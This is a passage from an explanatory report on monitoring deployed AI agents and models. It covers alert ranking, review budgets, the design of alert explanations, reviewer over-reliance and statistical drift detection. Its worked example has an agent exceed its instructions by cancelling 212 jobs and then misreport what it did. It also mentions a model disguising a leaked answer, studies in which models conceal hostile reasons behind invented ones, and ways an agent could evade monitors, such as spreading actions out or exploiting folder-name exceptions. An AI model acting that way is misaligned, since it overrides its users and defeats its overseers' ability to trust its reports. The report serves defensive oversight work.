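- how many alerts came from the same machine at around the same time
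- how many different kinds of alert came from that machine
- how rare that kind of alert was
- how irregular its timing was

On average, the combined score ranked a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% for severity alone. The best single feature was the number of different kinds of alert. A harmless misconfiguration often repeats one kind many times, while an attack with several steps tends to set off several kinds.

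Rarity alone did no better than chance on average, although Yang and colleagues found that rare patterns could help isolate real attacks. The test data may partly explain the difference. In one of the eight sets, the attack produced 98% of the alerts, so its alerts weren't rare.

The hardest set had 44 real alerts among 9,186. The top tenth of the combined ranking contained 43 of them, while a ranking by severity would have put about 29 there. Even with the combined ranking, an analyst would have to read 919 alerts to find the 43, a precision of about 5%, because real alerts were so rare.

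Ranking also adds a delay, because each alert's score depended on alerts from both before and after it. With a one-hour window, the delay is half an hour. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the average fell from 92% to 75%, barely better than severity alone. The method is therefore better suited to reviewing alerts later the same day than to deciding whether to let an action proceed.

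When risk is added up, the same busy agents may always top the list simply because they do more work. Dividing by the amount of activity can correct this. An attacker could also keep each total low by spreading actions over a longer period than the window covers, or across several agents. Keeping separate totals for each agent, user and task, over both hours and weeks, makes this harder.

### Different thresholds for different contexts

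A single threshold can be too strict for one group of agents and too loose for another. Suppose agents with access to live customer systems produce 5% of the million transcripts but 10 of the 20 bad ones. With the first-stage monitor from the example, an alert about one of these agents has a 15% chance of being real (9 of 59 alerts), compared with 0.9% for the other agents (9 of 959). Mistakes by these agents are also likely to do more harm. The company should lower the threshold for them and raise it for the rest to keep the total number of alerts within the same budget.

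Hospitals can similarly adjust alarm limits for each patient. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* describes a study in which training that included individual alarm settings reduced false alarms and alarm fatigue. Nurses often keep the default settings, according to the same review, so someone needs the time and authority to change them.

Local settings can also create blind spots that nobody revisits. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) studied nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. When a rule produced too many false alarms, its maintainers often added an exception, such as ignoring a particular backup program. They added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Many may still have been justified, but maintainers were no more likely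 to withdraw an exception when the rule was the only one covering a type of attack.

Some exceptions are also easy to abuse. Of those based on a file's name or location, 64.1% would apply to any program that used the right filename, without special privileges. A company that ignores deletions in folders called "test" creates the same weakness, because an agent can create a folder with that name. Each exception should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date, and should depend on something the agent can't change. A growing list of exceptions with no expiry dates suggests that the company is reducing alerts by monitoring less activity.

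### A fixed budget or a fixed threshold

With a fixed threshold, people are supposed to review every alert above a certain score. With a fixed budget, they review the highest-ranked cases until their time runs out. Results are similar in an ordinary week but differ in a bad one. The table applies the two-stage example to a team that can review 50 cases a week. The last column assumes the team reads alerts in an order unrelated to which ones are real.

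| Week | Alerts above the threshold | Real alerts among them | Real alerts the team reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34 | 14 | 14 |
| A harmless new tool multiplies false alerts by ten | 214 | 14 | about 3 |
| A faulty update raises bad transcripts from 20 to 400 | 308 | 288 | about 47 |

Uetz and colleagues favour ranking because a manually chosen threshold usually produces too many or too few alerts. In the second week, for example, a team that reads alerts in order of arrival would find about 3 of the 14 real ones and start the next week with 164 unread. With a good ranking, more of the 14 would be among the 50 that the team reads. In the quiet weeks, the team can also use the ranking to pick 16 cases to read from just below the threshold.

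With a fixed threshold, a jump in the number of alerts serves as a warning. In the third week, the number rises from 34 to 308. A team that received only the top 50 would notice that nearly all were real, but it wouldn't know how many more there were. Some of the roughly 241 real alerts left unread may also point to damage that somebody needs to repair. If the company can bring in more reviewers, a fixed threshold guarantees that equally serious cases get the same treatment every week.

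A ranked list can also hide a serious case on a day when many others score higher. Someone could exploit this by creating a lot of alarming but harmless activity. Uetz and colleagues point out that such diversions also work against teams that don't rank their alerts. Merging the resulting alerts into one case limits the damage whether or not a team ranks them.

For most teams, combining a fixed threshold with a ranking is better than using either alone. The most severe alerts get a fixed threshold and a guaranteed review, with extra staff on call. Reviewers spend their remaining time on the highest-ranked of the other alerts, preferably ranked daily so that a case from Monday doesn't wait until Friday to be compared with others. They also review a few randomly chosen cases that the monitor didn't flag. The software keeps counting every alert above the old threshold, including those nobody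 reads, and contacts a manager when the count jumps.

Unlike an emergency department, a company that runs AI agents can also reduce the number of new cases when there are too many alerts to review. If a faulty update is causing the alerts, pausing the affected agents or withdrawing the update will prevent more harm than reading transcripts faster.

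## What an alert must explain to the person who reads it

A monitor that alerts people has to give reasons along with its score. Before acting, the person who reads the alert must decide whether the score is right and what to do about it, and a bare "0.93" helps with neither. Software that blocks an action automatically needs only a score and a threshold. The block may need explaining too, for instance when a user complains or the law grants a right to an explanation, but only after it has taken effect.

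### What each reader needs

A reviewer reads one case at a time and has a few minutes for it, or half an hour if the transcript is long. An engineer reads hundreds of alerts together to find a shared cause, such as a new tool or an outdated instruction. Engineers need the same fields and labels in every alert, because alerts are hard to group if the monitor describes the same fault differently each time. An auditor reads the alert months later, when the company may have replaced the model, the monitor and the threshold, and has to work out what the reviewer knew at the time.

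| Part of the alert | Reviewer | Engineer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fired | The concern in one sentence, and its severity | A fixed code for the concern | The rule or prompt, threshold and software version in force that day |
| Evidence | The few lines that matter, with a link to the rest | The tool, task and model version in every similar case | An unaltered copy of what the reviewer saw |
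| Reference for normal | What the user allowed, or what similar agents usually do | How often this alert fired before and after each change | The data and dates behind the reference |
| Uncertainty | How often such alerts are real, and what is still unknown | Error rates for each tool and task | The estimate the reviewer saw at the time |
| Innocent explanations | The likeliest ones, each with a way to check it | Reviewers' reasons for closing past alerts | Which ones the reviewer ruled out, and how |
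| Available actions | What the reviewer can still do, and until when | Changes to the model, its instructions, the tool or the monitor | The action taken, with a name, time and reason |

The brain-bleed monitor's "decreased confidence" label covers only the first row. A radiologist would also need the detector's past error rate at that level of agreement, preferably measured in the same department.

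Companies often lack the records an auditor needs. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how people work with coding agents, logged or audited the agents' actions. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde reviewed 44 studies in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) and found that existing mechanisms rarely connect a monitor's signals to the model's history and to the people accountable for it. The simplest remedy is to save each alert exactly as the reviewer saw it. If a company later regenerates the explanation with a newer model, the auditor may read reasons the reviewer never saw.

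### One alert, written badly and well

Take the agent from the earlier example, which an engineer asked to cancel 12 test jobs on a shared cluster and which cancelled 212. A poor alert might read:

> CRITICAL: possible sabotage by agent 4471. Score 0.93. The agent took destructive action inconsistent with user intent and misrepresented the outcome. Please review.

The reviewer can't tell from this what the agent destroyed, whether 0.93 is unusual or whether there is still time to repair the damage. The word "sabotage" also suggests a motive for which the transcript contains no evidence. A better alert would contain the following:

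| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| What fired | The agent cancelled more jobs than the user allowed. Severity 2: real harm, no sign of deception. |
| Evidence | Instruction, 11:02: cancel the 12 test jobs started this morning and leave all others alone. Cluster log, 11:09: 212 cancellations, including 200 jobs that belonged to six other people. Agent's report, 11:10: "I've cancelled my test jobs." |
| Reference for normal | The user allowed 12 cancellations. |
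| Uncertainty | The cluster log confirms the number. The agent's reasoning points to a mistake but doesn't prove it. Of the last 50 alerts of this kind, 21 were real. |
| Innocent explanations | The six owners may have agreed to this: ask them. The agent may have taken the shared account for its own: the job list shows accounts, not people. |
| Available actions | Restart the 200 jobs from their last saved state (possible until 17:00). Pause the agent. Send the case to the security team. Close the alert and give a reason. |

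This version separates the number of cancellations, which is known from the log, from the agent's motive, which is still unknown. It also lets the reviewer restart the jobs before investigating the motive. If the innocent explanation about the shared account is right, an engineer can fix the job list so that other agents don't make the same mistake.

The alert describes the effect of the agent's command and links to the transcript for the command itself. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that previewing an action's effects helps people review it more closely and make better decisions, rather than only making them more confident. The idea is reasonable, since a command that cancels every job under an account looks the same whether the account holds 12 jobs or 212.

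### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its result, and notes that an explanation can have either property without the other. If a monitor flagged the cluster case only because the transcript contained the word "cancel", but wrote that the agent had exceeded its instructions, the explanation would be plausible and correct about the agent, but unfaithful because it misstated why the monitor raised the flag. Language models are especially prone to giving plausible but unfaithful explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that their explanations are plausible by default, because training on human writing rewards human-sounding answers.

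How much an unfaithful explanation matters depends on who reads it. The reviewer can still act correctly because the log shows 212 cancellations, whatever triggered the alert. But the explanation would mislead the engineer, who might keep a monitor that flags every transcript containing "cancel" and misses an agent that deletes jobs with another command. An auditor needs a faithful account of both the monitor's decision and the reviewer's, so reviewers should record their reasons when they decide.

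Even a faithful explanation can be hard to check. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three open models look for security flaws in code. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged each analysis, with access to the code, the model's reasoning, its answer and the correct answer. Of 34 analyses that people had judged wrong, the jury labelled only 4 incorrect, often choosing "partially correct" instead.

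In one case, a model claimed that hidden null characters in a text would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury of language models accepted this unanimously, although the overflow could not happen that way because the functions involved all stop at the first null character. A second human expert who received the same material as the jury agreed moderately with the original human labels (a kappa of 0.56), while the jury's agreement with either person was about 0.15. A company that uses language models to check alerts before people see them should therefore expect some false but confident technical claims to get through.

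### How far to trust each kind of explanation

Feature attributions divide a monitor's score among the parts of its input. They are exact when the score is a sum over those parts. If an agent's risk score of 1.2 comes from three actions that each added 0.4, each action contributed a third of it. An activation probe also computes a sum, but its terms are activations, which a reviewer can't interpret, and converting them into highlighted words requires an approximation. Engineers can test the highlighting by deleting the highlighted words, rerunning the monitor, and checking whether the score falls more than it does when they delete the same number of words at random.

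Li, Ma and colleagues ran a similar test inside a model. When they neutralised the pattern of activations that a probe had linked to identifying a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 cases when they neutralised random patterns. This is modest evidence that the pattern influenced the verdicts. However, a simple classifier that read only the text predicted the same reasoning steps about as well as the probe did, so a probe's score may reflect little more than what the model has already written.

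An alert can show the reviewer the most similar past alerts and how they ended. These cases faithfully explain the score if the monitor computes it by measuring distance from them. With any other monitor, a separate search selects the cases, and they may resemble the current alert in ways that did not affect its score. They still help the reviewer estimate uncertainty. For example, if four of the five most similar alerts came from staff testing the monitor, this one may have too. But a reviewer who relies on past cases can repeat an earlier reviewer's mistake, so the display should distinguish confirmed outcomes from alerts that were closed without confirmation.

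A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have led to a different result, such as "the monitor would not have flagged this if the agent had cancelled only its own jobs". An explanation can name a true reason and still be wrong about the result, because there may be other reasons for the flag. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examined explanations that 20 language models wrote for requests denied on more than one ground. Three judge models rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct, but their ratings barely distinguished changes that would have reversed the denial from changes that would not (0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance). One judge scored 0.97 when asked directly whether the changes would reverse the denial. Engineers can test a monitor's explanation without a judge by editing the transcript as the explanation describes and running the monitor again.

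A monitor model's written reasons are the easiest explanation to read, but they often omit what influenced the verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six language models from 2024 and 2025 to choose the better of two texts and explain their choice. They labelled one text as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. The swap made a 30-percentage-point difference to how often GPT-4o chose a given answer to a factual question, and a 71-point difference to how often Claude 3 Haiku chose a given piece of creative writing. Neither model mentioned the dates in its explanations. A date can be relevant to a factual answer, in which case the explanation should mention it. Two other models mentioned the dates in about half of their explanations of factual answers, and the labels still shifted their choices by more than 30 points.

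Engineers can easily test a transcript monitor with the same swap, by changing a detail that should not matter, such as the user's name or the agent's version number, and checking whether the verdict changes. If it does, the monitor's written reasons are incomplete, even if they sound sensible.

Making the monitor quote its evidence before it reaches a verdict may help. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this on five small models that compared pairs of equivalent summaries. The models first saw false labels for who had written each summary, then the true ones. When they gave a verdict directly, they changed it after the correction 76% to 85% of the time. When they had to quote passages for each criterion first, then score the summaries from those notes alone without editing them, they changed it only 5% to 22% of the time. Much of the improvement may come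 from the models recognising that the summaries were equally good, which they almost never did when they answered directly.

Software can check that a quoted passage appears in the transcript, which rules out invented evidence but not misleading selection. A strict quotation requirement could also make a monitor flag far fewer real problems. When Li, Ma and colleagues required their jury to quote code for every condition of a vulnerability, it stopped accepting bad analyses but labelled almost none of the good ones correct. Engineers therefore need to measure recall again after adding such a requirement.

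### The agent's account of itself

If a reviewer asks the agent why it cancelled 212 jobs, its answer is poor evidence of the real reason. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into the models' reasoning that told them to leave out an obvious choice. In one version, the sentence told the model to leave out Einstein because the model hated humans. The models included the obvious choice over 99% of the time before the insertion, but only 8% to 26% of the time with the hostile sentence.

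The researchers then asked the models why they had left it out. The models acknowledged the hostile reason in only 1% to 18% of answers, depending on the model, and usually invented a respectable one, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. They acknowledged milder reasons more often, in 14% to 71% of answers. The researchers wrote the inserted sentences, so the study doesn't measure how often models hide reasons of their own. Still, the results suggest that an alert should quote what the agent wrote before it acted and label anything it writes afterwards as unverified.

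Reasoning written beforehand can leave out important influences too. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. When an answer matched those preferences, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. All 15 recorded this less often when the information came from a tool, such as a search of the user's email, than when the same text was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed it by at most 7 points.

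This matters for coding agents because they get much of their information by using tools to read files, logs and web pages. If an agent concluded from a line in a file that every job under the account was its own, it might never mention that line in its reasoning. A good alert therefore includes what the agent read just before it acted. The experiment involved opinions, not code, so the size of the gap could be quite different for coding agents.

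A model's reasoning can omit an influence without the rest of it being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It also shows how much measurements of faithfulness depend on the judge model. When one small judge model labeled a piece of reasoning as admitting a hint's influence, the label was right only 36% of the time, compared with 80% for a judge based on GPT-4o.

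Agents' reasoning will probably become less useful as an explanation. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect measures of monitorability: how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write in it. Both tend to increase as training advances, so OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning. AISI has tracked properties that make models easier to monitor in its tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Alerts based on system logs and the agent's actions will be less affected than those based on its stated intentions.

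### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer who reads an alert may trust the monitor and pause an agent that did nothing wrong, or trust the agent's reasoning and dismiss a real problem.

Early experiments gave little support to the idea that explanations cure over-reliance on AI. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports that several groups, including Bansal and colleagues (2021), found that explanations made people agree with an AI system more often whether or not it was right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports an experiment with 199 people in which Buçinca and colleagues (2021) reduced over-reliance with "cognitive forcing" where explanations had failed to reduce it. One form of cognitive forcing makes people give their own answer before they see the machine's.

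Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) cite Buçinca's work and a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in *Human-AI Complementarity* for the view that over-reliance is often a rational trade-off, in which people accept an answer when checking it would take more effort than it seems worth. If so, explanations help by making answers easier to check, and those that only make answers more convincing do harm.

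Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on people judging AI outputs. An AI fact-checker rated 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, and the researchers focused on the 280 it was least confident about. This resembles a monitoring pipeline that sends only its doubtful cases to people. The researchers recruited ten groups online, averaging 72 people each, and showed each group a different amount of the fact-checker's work. The table shows the share of ratings that three of the groups got right.

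| What people saw | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the fact-checker | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Showing people only the evidence helped when the fact-checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding its reasoning and verdicts helped more when it was right but misled people when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy was not significantly better than with no help. Adding a confidence score didn't prevent this, even though the scores were fairly accurate and the display warned that the rating could be wrong.

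The benefit also faded with practice. In a later round, with about 470 people per group from the same pool, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the hard cases, evidence alone no longer improved accuracy, and the full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, significantly reduced it. Explanations may therefore help experienced reviewers of agent transcripts less than new reviewers, and a company that tests an alert design only on new staff could overestimate how much it helps experienced staff.

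Other recent experiments support this. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Seeing the model's leading answers made people much more accurate when it was right, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy when it was wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of the question, without seeing the model's answers, didn't show this imbalance.

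People's opinions of explanations are a poor guide to their value. In a fact-checking experiment with about 200 people (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026), participants rated explanations as more helpful than no explanation. They reported using the explanations in 55.5% of cases when the AI system was right and in 48.1% when it was wrong. Some participants spotted errors in the system's logic by reading its explanations, but the 7-point difference shows that most had trouble telling when to ignore them.

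Reviewers can also become less careful over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who reviewed AI agents' code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

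Yu and colleagues could not measure whether the agents' code had improved. If it had, some of the extra approvals were justified. They think habit is the more likely explanation because the reviewers who began approving more also tended to comment less. But a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on, so better code could produce the same pattern.

### Presenting an alert so that people check it

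These results support showing the evidence first and the monitor's verdict last. In the cluster case, the reviewer would read the instruction, the log and the agent's report, then record how many jobs the user had allowed the agent to cancel and how many it had cancelled. The software would show the monitor's severity level and reasons only after that. This combines cognitive forcing with the smaller questions that avoided over-reliance in the 2026 experiment. The monitor would still have some influence, because the reviewer knows that something triggered the alert and can infer its severity if it arrives in an urgent queue.

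The extra step takes time and could also reduce accuracy. *Justified or Just Convincing?* notes that such interventions reduce over-reliance without making people better at judging when to rely on the system. Reviewers who learn to distrust the monitor could dismiss more of its true alerts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that nobody has tested cognitive forcing on code changes by autonomous agents. A company could try it on half of its alerts, including some whose correct answer it already knows, and compare reviewers' decisions with those on the other half.

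Innocent explanations need the same care. Jain and colleagues tested a debate format, in which people saw one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. This removed the over-reliance, but people no longer did better than they did without help, and they may have ignored both arguments. An alert that only lists reasons for and against suspicion could fail to help in the same way. If each innocent explanation comes with a check, such as asking the six owners about their jobs, the reviewer has something to find out.

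### A simple monitor or a more accurate one

Some monitors use rules short enough to read, so the rule itself explains the alert. If a rule flags any agent that cancels more jobs than its user allowed, the reviewer can see exactly why an alert fired. An engineer can correct the rule, and an auditor can apply it to the same data years later and get the same result. A large model that reads whole transcripts may catch more, but nobody can fully explain its decisions, and reproducing one requires the same model version and input.

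A company catches a bad case only if the monitor flags it and a reviewer recognises the problem, so the share it catches is the monitor's recall multiplied by the share of true alerts that reviewers recognise. Suppose 20 transcripts a week are bad. A simple monitor flags 10 of them, and clear explanations let reviewers recognise 95% of those, so the company catches 9.5. An opaque monitor flags 14.4, as in the two-stage example, but reviewers recognise only 75%, so the company catches 10.8. The opaque monitor catches more as long as reviewers recognise more than 66% of its true alerts (9.5/14.4).

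Unclear alerts take longer to investigate, which can reverse this result. If each of the opaque monitor's 34 weekly alerts took an hour instead of half an hour, a team with 22 hours would read about two-thirds of them and catch only about 7 bad transcripts. The simple monitor would then be the better choice, provided the team could still read all its alerts.

Simple rules don't always produce useful alerts. The rule that checked an aircraft's position was easy to explain but barely better than chance at finding the runway model's errors. Simple rules also miss misbehaviour that nobody foresaw.

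Companies can often avoid the choice by using the opaque monitor to find cases and ordinary evidence to explain them. A second program can collect the user's instruction, the relevant commands and the system logs for every flagged transcript. The reviewer then judges the transcript from those records, without needing to know how the monitor computed its score. Jain and colleagues' results support this arrangement, since quoted evidence helped people even though the fact-checker's verdicts on the same sentences were often wrong.

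The arrangement fails if the company discards every alert for which the program finds no evidence. Monitors that read activations are most valuable when an agent's text and actions look innocent, as with the leaked answer that an early version of Mythos Preview disguised. In those cases, a search for visible evidence is likely to find nothing. A company should therefore keep part of its review budget for unexplained high scores and label them as such, so that the reviewer knows to investigate from the beginning.

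## Detecting slow change across many cases

Some faults show up only across many cases, because no single case is worth an alert. Missing one faint bleed is an ordinary mistake for a brain-bleed detector, but the hospital needs to know if the detector misses twice as many as last year. One coding agent skipping a test hardly matters, but a steady rise in skipped tests across the fleet could mean that an update has made the agents less careful. To find such changes, a monitor computes a signal over a day, a month or a few hundred cases and compares it with the same signal from a reference period.

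Many organisations have no system for detecting slow change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Clinicians usually check average performance by hand from time to time. They may notice a decline only after it has harmed patients, and an average can hide a decline that affects one group.

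### Four kinds of change

Dolin and colleagues distinguish data drift, concept drift, and changes in how often each outcome occurs. Corrupted data is a fourth kind, because the patients may be the same as before and only the records differ.

| What changes | Example | Visible without correct answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (data drift) | A hospital scans more elderly patients | Yes |
| Outcome frequencies | Flu becomes more common in winter | Partly, through the model's outputs |
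| Relation between inputs and correct outputs (concept drift) | A new guideline changes which patients a hospital admits | No |
| Accuracy of the records (corruption) | A software update turns blank fields into zeros | Often, unless the wrong values look plausible |

A change in how blank fields are filled can distort a model's predictions. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, built a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Its most useful input was the time since the patient's last admission, and the researchers entered three years when it was blank. If an update turned those blanks into zeros, the model would treat people with no recorded admission as if they had been in hospital that day. A monitor could detect this from the jump in zeros, without knowing who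 was later admitted.

A change in outcome frequencies is harder to identify. The brain-bleed detector found 60% of bleeds and wrongly reported bleeding on 4% of the other scans. If 20% of scans show bleeding, it reports bleeding on 0.6 × 20% + 0.04 × 80%, or about 15% of scans. Suppose it later reports bleeding on only 10%. If its accuracy hasn't changed, the share of scans that show bleeding has fallen to (0.10 − 0.04)/(0.60 − 0.04), or about 11%. But the detector would also report bleeding on 10% of scans if 20% still showed bleeding and it now found only 34% of bleeds. The hospital needs correct diagnoses for some of the scans to tell which change occurred.

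Several kinds of change can also happen at once. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict which patients will die or enter hospital within 90 days. Its precision fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. Nineteen inputs had shifted markedly, but a version retrained without the suspect inputs drifted just as much.

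The outcome's base rate had also fallen, from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%. The analysis always flagged the 10% of patients with the highest scores, so precision equals recall times the base rate, divided by 0.1. Recall stayed at about 48%, so the lower base rate accounts for nearly all of the fall in precision.

### The population stability index

The population stability index, which banks use to check credit-scoring models, measures how far the shares of cases in a set of groups, or bins, have moved. If pᵢ is the share of reference cases in bin i and qᵢ is the share of new cases, then

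index = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Suppose 50% of a hospital's scans used to come from the emergency department, 30% from in-patients and 20% from out-patients, and this month the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Source of scans | Reference | This month | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 × ln(0.50/0.40) = 0.022 |
| In-patient | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Out-patient | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 × ln(0.20/0.30) = 0.041 |
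| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.063 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes the usual rule of thumb, by which an index below 0.1 means no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. A monitor using this rule would therefore not flag the index of 0.063.

This rule ignores the number of cases. Even if nothing has changed, the shares in a small batch will differ from the reference by chance, and every difference adds to the index. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give its approximate distribution when there is no drift:

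index ~ χ²(B − 1) × (1/m + 1/n)

Here B is the number of bins, m and n are the sizes of the two samples, and χ²(B − 1) is a chi-squared variable with an average of B − 1. When the reference is much larger than the batch, the index therefore averages roughly (B − 1)/batch size if there is no drift. With three bins, this noise floor is 0.04 for a batch of 50 scans and 0.01 for a batch of 200.

If nothing had changed, about one in five batches of 50 scans would have an index of 0.063 or more, but only about one in 500 batches of 200 scans would. That value is weak evidence of change in a batch of 50 and strong evidence in a batch of 200. Fixed limits therefore lead banks to rebuild models too often when samples are small and not often enough when they are large, according to *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023). A monitor can instead compute its limit from the batch size. With three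 bins and a 5% false alarm rate, the limit is 0.12 for 50 scans and 0.03 for 200.

The formula works poorly when bins are nearly empty. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least five expected cases per bin and at least 400 cases in the smaller sample. An empty bin makes the index undefined, because the formula then takes the logarithm of zero or divides by zero. A related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is still defined when a bin is empty in one sample. It raised fewer false alarms in small samples, but in a simulation with 200 cases per sample it detected 27% of real shifts, compared with 32% for the index.

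### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

For a quantity such as age, the choice of bins is arbitrary and can hide a change within a bin. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test avoids bins. Let F(x) be the share of cases with a value of x or less. The test finds the value at which the reference and new shares differ most:

D = maximum over x of |F_reference(x) − F_new(x)|

If 40% of the reference patients were 60 or younger but only 25% of this month's are, D is at least 0.15. When the reference sample is much larger than the monthly batch, a difference is significant at the 5% level if D exceeds about 1.36/√n, where n is the batch size. That threshold is 0.19 for 50 patients and 0.10 for 200, so a D of 0.15 would count as drift only in the larger batch.

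The test examines one input at a time and becomes too sensitive in very large samples. For a company with a million transcripts a week, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would be statistically significant, though probably of no practical importance. At that scale, the size of the gap is more informative than the test result. The test is also less sensitive to changes among extreme values, for which Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson–Darling test.

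### The cumulative-sum chart

Both of these methods compare one batch with a reference, so a small decline could stay below the limit every month. A cumulative-sum chart adds up small departures over time. To monitor whether a model's accuracy stays above a minimum c, set xₜ to 1 if answer t is correct and 0 if it is wrong, then compute

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + c − xₜ)

S starts at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. Taking the maximum with zero keeps S from becoming negative during a long good period, which would delay detection of a later decline.

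Suppose a hospital wants at least 90% of the detector's reports of bleeding to be right. Each correct report subtracts 0.1 from the total, and each wrong one adds 0.9. At the 93% precision that Fang and colleagues measured, the total tends to fall back to zero. If precision drops to 80%, the total rises by 0.1 per report on average, so a limit of 5 triggers the alarm after about 50 reports. A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. Precision also falls when bleeding becomes rarer, so an alarm doesn't prove that the detector has changed.

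A chart can track a model's outputs even when there are no correct answers to compare them with. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes charts of how often AI tools report each finding on chest X-rays, adjusted for patients' age and sex. Separate limits signal when a tool reports a finding too often or too rarely.

### False alarms when nothing has changed

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested how often drift detectors raise alarms when there is no drift. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from a public data set on adults' incomes, which has 14 inputs, and compared it with the same data, so every alarm was false. In a second test, Singh gradually raised the ages in the data to see which detectors would raise an alarm.

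Besides the index and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the study covered a classifier that distinguishes new records from reference records and two statistical tests that compare all the inputs at once (least-squares density difference and maximum mean discrepancy). The table gives averages over five repetitions. The last two columns show the share of drift days with an alarm, in batches of 200.

| Detector | False alarm days of 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Ages up by 5 years | Ages up by 20 years |
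|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30 | 29 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The noise floor explains the index's result at batches of 50. With Singh's ten bins, the floor is 9/50, or 0.18, just below the alarm limit of 0.2. With 14 inputs, at least one would exceed the limit by chance almost every day. At batches of 100, however, the formula predicts about 7 alarm days if an alarm on any input counts, far fewer than the 29 Singh found. Nearly empty bins are a likely reason, since some inputs, such as country of origin, have values that rarely occur.

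Running many tests creates a similar problem. If a monitor tests 14 unrelated inputs every day, each at the 5% level, it will raise at least one false alarm on about half of all days. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.36% for each. Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the study's tables show identical counts with and without it for all three statistical tests and all ten batch sizes.

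The uncorrected counts are also lower than expected. A single test at the 5% level should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged at most 0.4, so the supposedly uncorrected runs may already have included a correction. The study is still good evidence against using the index with fixed limits on small batches, but it doesn't show what the correction achieves. Real systems could also produce more alarms than these random draws, because weekends and holidays change the inputs without making the model worse.

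### Whether changed inputs make a model worse

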